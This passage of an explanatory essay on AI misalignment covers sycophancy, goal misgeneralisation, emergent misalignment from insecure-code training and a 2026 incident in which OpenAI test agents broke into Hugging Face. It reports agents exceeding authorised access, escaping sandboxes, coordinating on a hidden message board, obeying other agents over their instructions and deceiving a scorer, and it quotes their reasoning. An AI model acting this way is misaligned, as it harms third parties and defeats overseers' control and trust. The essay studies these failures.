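A single sycophancy score can also mislead. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models on moral questions and found that the models that changed their verdicts when a user stated the opposite opinion were not generally the ones that did so when a user merely questioned their answer. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than usual after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

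### A product defect or a drifting objective

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Much about the episode fits this description. OpenAI released a bad version, noticed within days and restored the old one without any interference from GPT-4o. It also found gaps in its testing and promised to fill them.

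Others think the system had begun to pursue the wrong goal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval and exploits the quirks of the people who rate it. This description fits the cause better, because OpenAI rewarded what users liked in the moment and training produced more of it. There was no coding error that an engineer could have found and corrected.

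By the definitions used here, the updated model was unaligned with its makers. OpenAI's intentions were on record, since its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The model was probably capable of better, because a change to its instructions reduced the problem overnight. The case fits well into Hollander's category of reward misspecification, which he counts as both a bug and misalignment.

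"Drifting" is a less accurate word, because the objective changed when people at OpenAI changed the rewards. A habit of agreeing is also different from a plan to win approval. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that GPT-4o sought good ratings in any other way, such as deceiving its testers or asking users for a thumbs-up.

The rollback removed a sudden increase in sycophancy but left the ordinary level in place, so the defect view falls short in treating it as the end of the matter. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March, weeks before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Models from other companies also flatter people, though none received OpenAI's update.

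Cheng and colleagues think companies have little reason to reduce that level, because people in their experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The market may therefore limit flattery to about the level people enjoy, which could still be more than is good for them.

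## Models trained on insecure code (2025): aims that nobody wrote

ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody rewarded. In 2025 researchers trained the same model, GPT-4o, to write insecure code, and it began to give violent advice and to say that AI should enslave humans. A simpler experiment with a video game shows how a system can learn the wrong thing even when the reward is correct.

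### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points, 10 of them, only for reaching the coin. The computer generated many levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

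The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always led to the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two mattered, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small lead may be due only to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

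This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little of the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues' formal test compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. In one, the agent picks its moves to raise some reward. In the other, it is a device that follows fixed rules. Each probability is averaged over all the rewards the agent might be pursuing or all the rules it might be following. If the path is more probable under the reward explanation and the agent still scores badly on the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. An agent that fell into the lava would have shown a capability failure instead.

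They found the same thing in other games. In one, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers instead provided two keys for every chest, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

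The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent find them anywhere. But somebody first has to realise that the coin's position matters, and these researchers knew because they had chosen the position themselves.

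### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The coin agent at least learned something close to what its trainers rewarded. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a stranger result, first published in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. One request was for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also let every user of the computer read, alter or run the copy.

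As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and how to make money quickly. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise of Nazi ideology and advice to break the law. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

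It was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1. Lack of ability is therefore a poor explanation, especially as GPT-4o had answered the same questions harmlessly before the extra training. To narrow down the cause, the researchers compared several versions of the model:

| Further training | What the comparison tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | The main experiment | 20% of answers misaligned |
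| None | Whether GPT-4o was like this already | 0% |
| Secure code | Whether any extra training on code has this effect | No similar misbehaviour |
| Complying with harmful requests | Whether the model has merely stopped refusing | Complies with harmful requests, but no broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | Whether the code alone has this effect | No similar misbehaviour |

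The last and most informative comparison used the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code, but the users asked for security holes and gave an innocent reason, such as teaching a class. The model trained on this version did not go wrong in the same way, so bad code alone does not seem to explain the problem. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to show. An assistant that gives a teacher the faulty example she asked for is being helpful, whereas one that slips a security hole into ordinary work looks malicious. On this hypothesis, training on the malicious-looking answers makes the model more likely to act like a malicious assistant in general, not only when it writes code.

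Several of the same researchers later found that giving an innocent reason for the insecure code protects against misalignment less well than it had seemed to. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the eight questions inside a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, much as in the training data. GPT-4.1, trained on the code with innocent reasons, then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, up from near zero on the plain questions. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero both ways. GPT-4o trained on the code with innocent reasons also stayed close to zero, at 0.3%.

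Training examples can make a model misaligned even if they contain nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instructions and trained a fresh copy of the model on the numbers alone. Many of the numbers had unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The copy became misaligned too, most strongly when the format of a question resembled the training data.

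### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Companies don't deliberately train their assistants on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point because it can arise during ordinary training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study published in November 2025, in which researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments.

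The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended. It also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues in test scenarios, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. In one scenario, it was working in customer service when it found a hidden message from a hacking group offering to free it if it installed a back door. It declined. In its written reasoning, it considered that refusing could mean "missing an opportunity to remove my safety constraints", but decided that the risk of being caught was too high.

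Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at cheats such as ending the program before any test ran. In one later scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager broke the rules. The researchers wanted to see whether it would invent a violation. The model became more misaligned across such tests in training runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did.

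The misbehavior does not always spread so widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The small amount of cheating needed to start the habit is more worrying. In Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez's *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat from training data in which only 1% of the examples contained cheating, and reinforcement learning then spread the cheating to other kinds of task.

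### Looking for the cause inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these down into about 2.1 million features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. They picked out the features that had become more active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down to see what changed.

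Ten features affected misalignment most. The one with the strongest effect responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions.

They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a villain makes the model more likely to write insecure code, which the fine-tuning rewards, but it also affects the model's answers about unrelated subjects such as marriage and world government. Soligo and others offer a reason why training doesn't produce a narrower change. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their work, becoming generally misaligned fits the training examples better and is more stable than learning to misbehave only in the one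 task.

Attempts to find where the villain persona comes from have had mixed results. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, more than the bad training ever had. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that an AI model wrote from the same material did, so the form or phrasing of the text must matter as well as its subject.

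Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and data, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Putting the same content into a different format, such as medical advice written as code, cut misalignment by about half.

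They also compared how different kinds of bad training shifted the direction of a model's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model worse. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single villainous persona is behind every case. They are weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' narrower finding that particular features have a causal effect, because that finding is based on experiments that turned those features up and down.

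After the loss of Ariane 5, investigators reran the software and found the one unprotected conversion that had failed. Researchers can easily show that insecure code changed a model's behaviour by training one model on insecure code and another on secure code, then comparing them. They know the cause about as surely as the Ariane board did. But the board could also explain why the conversion failed and predict that it would fail again on the same trajectory. No one can yet examine a set of training data and explain or predict a model's behaviour in that way.

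*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to predict whether training a given model on a set of data would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy. On questions where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%. Models also did badly when predicting the effect on themselves. In the best method, one model inspected the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour, and these ratings were combined with figures on how common each fault was. This method was right 69.7% of the time, which makes it useful as a warning but much less precise than finding the faulty line in a program.

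### Remedies, and what they leave behind

The first results on repair were encouraging. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, even though it has nothing to do with programming.

Some of this ease may be an accident of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. The model recovered within 40 examples of sound advice and resisted a second round of bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad training worked.

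Another remedy is to add an instruction during the bad training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If each training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the researchers remove the instruction afterwards, the model still tends to use capitals but answers in English. The instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, so training does little to make Spanish a general habit. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced misalignment once the instruction was removed. This also helps to explain the result of the control in which the user gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, since the request itself called for the bad code.

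The November 2025 study applied the same idea to cheating. When the training instructions allowed cheating, the model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. In Jose and Stastny's replication, cheating models trained this way scored much like models that had never cheated. They mention another replication, by Golechha and others, that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried to instil the idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated view of cheating is apparently a poor predictor of how misaligned it will become after learning to cheat. *Inoculation Midtraining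 with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a different form of advance training, which lowered the misalignment rate on unrelated questions from 0.41 to 0.17.

Dubiński and colleagues checked whether such remedies remove misalignment or only hide it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to write its answers as Python code, as in its training data, the figure was 25%, so testing it only on the standard questions would have made it seem safe.

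Later training on good examples did much better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even in the Python format. With inoculation, the inoculating instruction could itself become a trigger. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did with the training instruction. Some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The problem was smaller but remained in tests closer to how companies train models, where a model learns from its own answers or from written reasoning.

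### Whether these models have aims

People who worry about unaligned AI have long predicted that training would give models broad dispositions that nobody specified and nobody can find by reading code, and they see this in these results. The November 2025 study reported some support for the concern that models which learn to reward hack "may develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations".

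Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that words such as "goal" and "intention" often go beyond the evidence. A model may produce a sinister answer because it is playing a role, because the instructions were ambiguous or because it has learned to finish tasks whatever the consequences, and few experiments distinguish these causes. The measurements are also unreliable, since the share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off points. They also trained a small model on harmless but eccentric tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were scored as misaligned, so unusual training of any kind may cause some of the effect.

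A single rate also hides which kinds of misbehaviour a model shows. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The coin agent is the strongest example of a system with an aim of its own. From almost anywhere in a level, it gets round obstacles to reach the right-hand end, and assuming that it is heading right predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it wants the coin. That is enough to count as having an aim by the modest standard Dung borrows from Dennett.

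After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, four in five of its answers were acceptable, and praising Nazis, giving bad advice and writing faulty code do not serve any single goal. Betley and colleagues call the harm "non-goal-directed", so it is fair to call it a disposition but not an aim. The models that learned to cheat come closer to having an aim, because they sabotaged research on cheating, which would help them keep cheating. But they did this in scenarios that researchers had set up, where role-play is hard to rule out.

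An agent with access to a company's computers can do the same damage whether or not it is only imitating a villain. The distinction matters more for the prediction of disaster, which depends on a system pursuing one result across many situations and resisting attempts to change it. GPT-4o did neither, and training it on 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore its earlier behavior.

Careful training corrects such faults once people have found them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, since they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had questions that brought it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester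 who did not know about the recipes would have had little reason to mention fishing.

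## The Hugging Face break-in (July 2026): many agents acting on their own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had staged this attack, unlike the scenarios in which models sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

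Two investigations reported on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, which a technical report sets out in more detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and why. Two of its three researchers were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research.

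### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It tested them with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded.

OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. To keep the test closed, it ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. Most of the agents involved used a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

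The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's intention was therefore on record before the event, as Großmann recommends. But the test did not match the instructions. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's scoring program also checked only whether an agent had the right flag, not how the agent got it.

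The agents did not know how lenient the scorer was. Some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine their methods. Within hours they found a way to cheat that gave them the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. Instead they spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained the flag honestly. The attack on Hugging Face was part of that effort, and it did not improve their scores.

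### From the first message to the alarm

The behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a workaround. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a message asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents began finding such messages the next day and wrote their own.

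| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from training runs that were meant to be offline | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of a shared service inside OpenAI | Staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests |
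| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed | OpenAI's tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
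| 20–21 July | Lost their access as OpenAI cleaned up | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Within a few hours of the first post on the new message board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July one agent showed the others a working way into Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined the attack.

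According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of its computers. They ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used somebody's account on another service to store files. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

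### The missed warnings

Almost eight weeks passed between the first time OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving and the alert that led the company to stop the tests, whereas Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a program that was visibly losing money. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

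The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The staff who investigated that alarm traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared service as a message board. They could have ended the test, but the on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but only as a side effect.

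OpenAI had systems that monitored its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, after the attack had already lost most of its organisers.

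### What the agents knew

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the break-in, gave a fairly reassuring early account. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had already described the models as trying to solve the test, without malice.

The agents' written reasoning, which became public a month later, suggests that they acted without malice but that some knew the attack was unauthorised. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that believed OpenAI wanted it to attack Hugging Face.

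A few agents refused. One worked out that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes another agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others were oddly selective about what they objected to. Two agents were using a computer that agents had broken into when one asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. The other vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the first agent complied.

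Agents rarely held to such scruples when other agents pressed them to go ahead. One agent hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's system because that would be "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A second agent, which had no more authority than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Those agents generally decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and they did not look for one. Some agents also falsified parts of their own work records, but the investigators found only small trials of this, in about 7% of the transcripts, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

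### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack as a familiar kind of cheating, in which agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but conclude that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

They base this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system sorted the agents' stated reasons, and an agent could have more than one:

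| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully and found the two motives hard to separate.

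The rest of the evidence favours their account. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no honest solution to steal. They also had the flag, but believed it would not be enough on its own. OpenAI partly concedes this in its shorter summary, which describes agents that had found the correct flag days earlier but continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer.

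The difference affects how worried people should be. Answers help an agent with only one or a few tasks. An agent that investigates the scorer is trying to control the measurement, and what it learns could help it pass any task without doing the work. Samuel's checkers program could only play better or worse, and had no way to find out how anyone counted the pieces.

### How training may have produced this

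OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found four patterns that it thinks contributed: reward hacking, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It compares the reward hacking with that of its 2016 boat-racing agent.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. It had briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then decided, "We just need solve. Fine." In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on, in at least one run that contributed to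 the research model.

OpenAI says the communication had a different origin. The company trains its models to share work through an approved tool when several agents have the same job. It believes the models generalised from this and began to contact other agents when they had no such tool and no common job. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, nobody at first rewarded agents for setting up a secret message board. The agents applied a useful habit from training where nobody wanted it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

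This explanation is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's own analysis. The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and nearly everything they read came from 7 to 13 July.

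They had six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves, although OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also had too much evidence to read themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so they needed AI agents to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they were slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They warn that their report may therefore be too charitable to the agents it describes, and they can't rule out that the model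 misled them.

### What autonomy added

The agents could work for days without anyone approving their steps. A long run gives an agent more time to solve a hard problem and more occasions to do something forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the break-in, makes this point about a model that staff were using internally. OpenAI had paused access to that model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. In the ExploitGym runs, agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board.

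Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of finding a forbidden way round an obstacle (the figures here are invented). Its chance of finding one is 0.8% over eight hours and almost 10% over 100 hours. If 1,000 agents work at once and share what they find, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a way in the first hour, and then all of them can use it.

Unlike the Morris worm, the agents could also replace routes that people had closed. OpenAI closed the agents' known routes on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found new ones. When Hugging Face's defences rejected some of their connections as coming from bots, the agents looked for connections that would be accepted. Nobody had programmed them to do this at Hugging Face or anywhere else.

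The investigators judged that sharing work let the agents achieve things no single agent could. The agent that started the new board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left. The newcomer became a manager, and while it was active it wrote about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from them. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

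Pooling their work also drew agents away from their assigned tasks. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others collected login details and access in case someone could use them later. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The 1,200 agents coordinated poorly. They duplicated each other's work, spread false theories and blocked each other's programs, and one complained that others had "ignored our pause requests". Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never used the board, but those that did needed little persuasion to join in.

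### Misaligned agents or a badly built test

One explanation of the incident is that the people who set up the test were almost entirely to blame. OpenAI gave very persistent agents tasks that had no solution, let them share a service with serious flaws, switched off safeguards and then ignored alarms. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. If OpenAI had removed those tasks or sealed the sandboxes properly, the attack would probably not have happened. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events.

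Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in an essay in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the break-in a major warning shot. A reader replied with a related argument, suggesting that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

This is a fair description of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't show that they were aligned. OpenAI had told them to use one weakness in one program, and they worked hard at something else. They also meet both conditions for misalignment that OpenAI's researchers proposed in 2021. They could tell what OpenAI wanted, because they wrote that the attack was out of bounds, and they were able to comply, since some agents did. In OpenAI's later experiments, giving its models the standing instructions and software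 from its products could cut attempts to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

That last result also supports the people who blame the test, because it suggests that better working conditions would have prevented most of the harm. It is less reassuring about the models, because Dubiński and colleagues found that remedies can hide misbehaviour without removing it, and OpenAI measured the improvement on the same test that had gone wrong.

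Evidence from another company suggests that a rare combination of events was less important than it seemed. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got past restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

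In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September, and it judged their effects on the outside world to be minimal. Still, models from a different company, doing more ordinary work, also went past limits when they could have stopped. This weakens the claim that only a swarm of agents given impossible hacking tasks would behave this way.

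The two explanations of the Hugging Face break-in are therefore compatible. Poor containment let the agents escape and allowed the harm to spread, but it does not explain why most of the agents on the board joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were inclined to do.

The depth of that inclination is less certain. In Hollander's scheme, the agents come closest to knowing reward-satisfaction, where a system openly breaks its rules for a reward, though they partly hid what they did from the scorer. The investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, and no plan that extended beyond the test and the other agents. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some agents just noted this or waited for access to return.

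### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of its training of newer ones. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, the staff on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also rewarding agents for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken, and training them to distrust orders from unknown agents.

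Despite these measures, a different research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research models. The company's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to work when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself.

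This would have been very useful on 20 September. It would have helped less in July, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, and OpenAI took weeks to reach that point. Another change, set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, deals with part of that delay. The policy is to train models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it.

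*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic, too, has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Neither company can do the same for all the agents it sells, because many customers buy them to use the web.

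## From these cases to a planetary disaster: the argument step by step

None of the failures described so far threatened civilisation. Researchers who expect a planetary disaster expect it to come from AI systems that do not exist yet. They use today's systems as evidence for some steps of their argument, but they do not claim that incidents like these will simply get bigger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI brought the argument to a wide readership in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, have made less absolute versions of it. The argument has five premises:

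1. People will build AI that pursues long-range goals better than they can.
2. Present methods cannot reliably give such AI goals that people would endorse.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without a shutdown, so such AI would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Such AI could prevail over human resistance.
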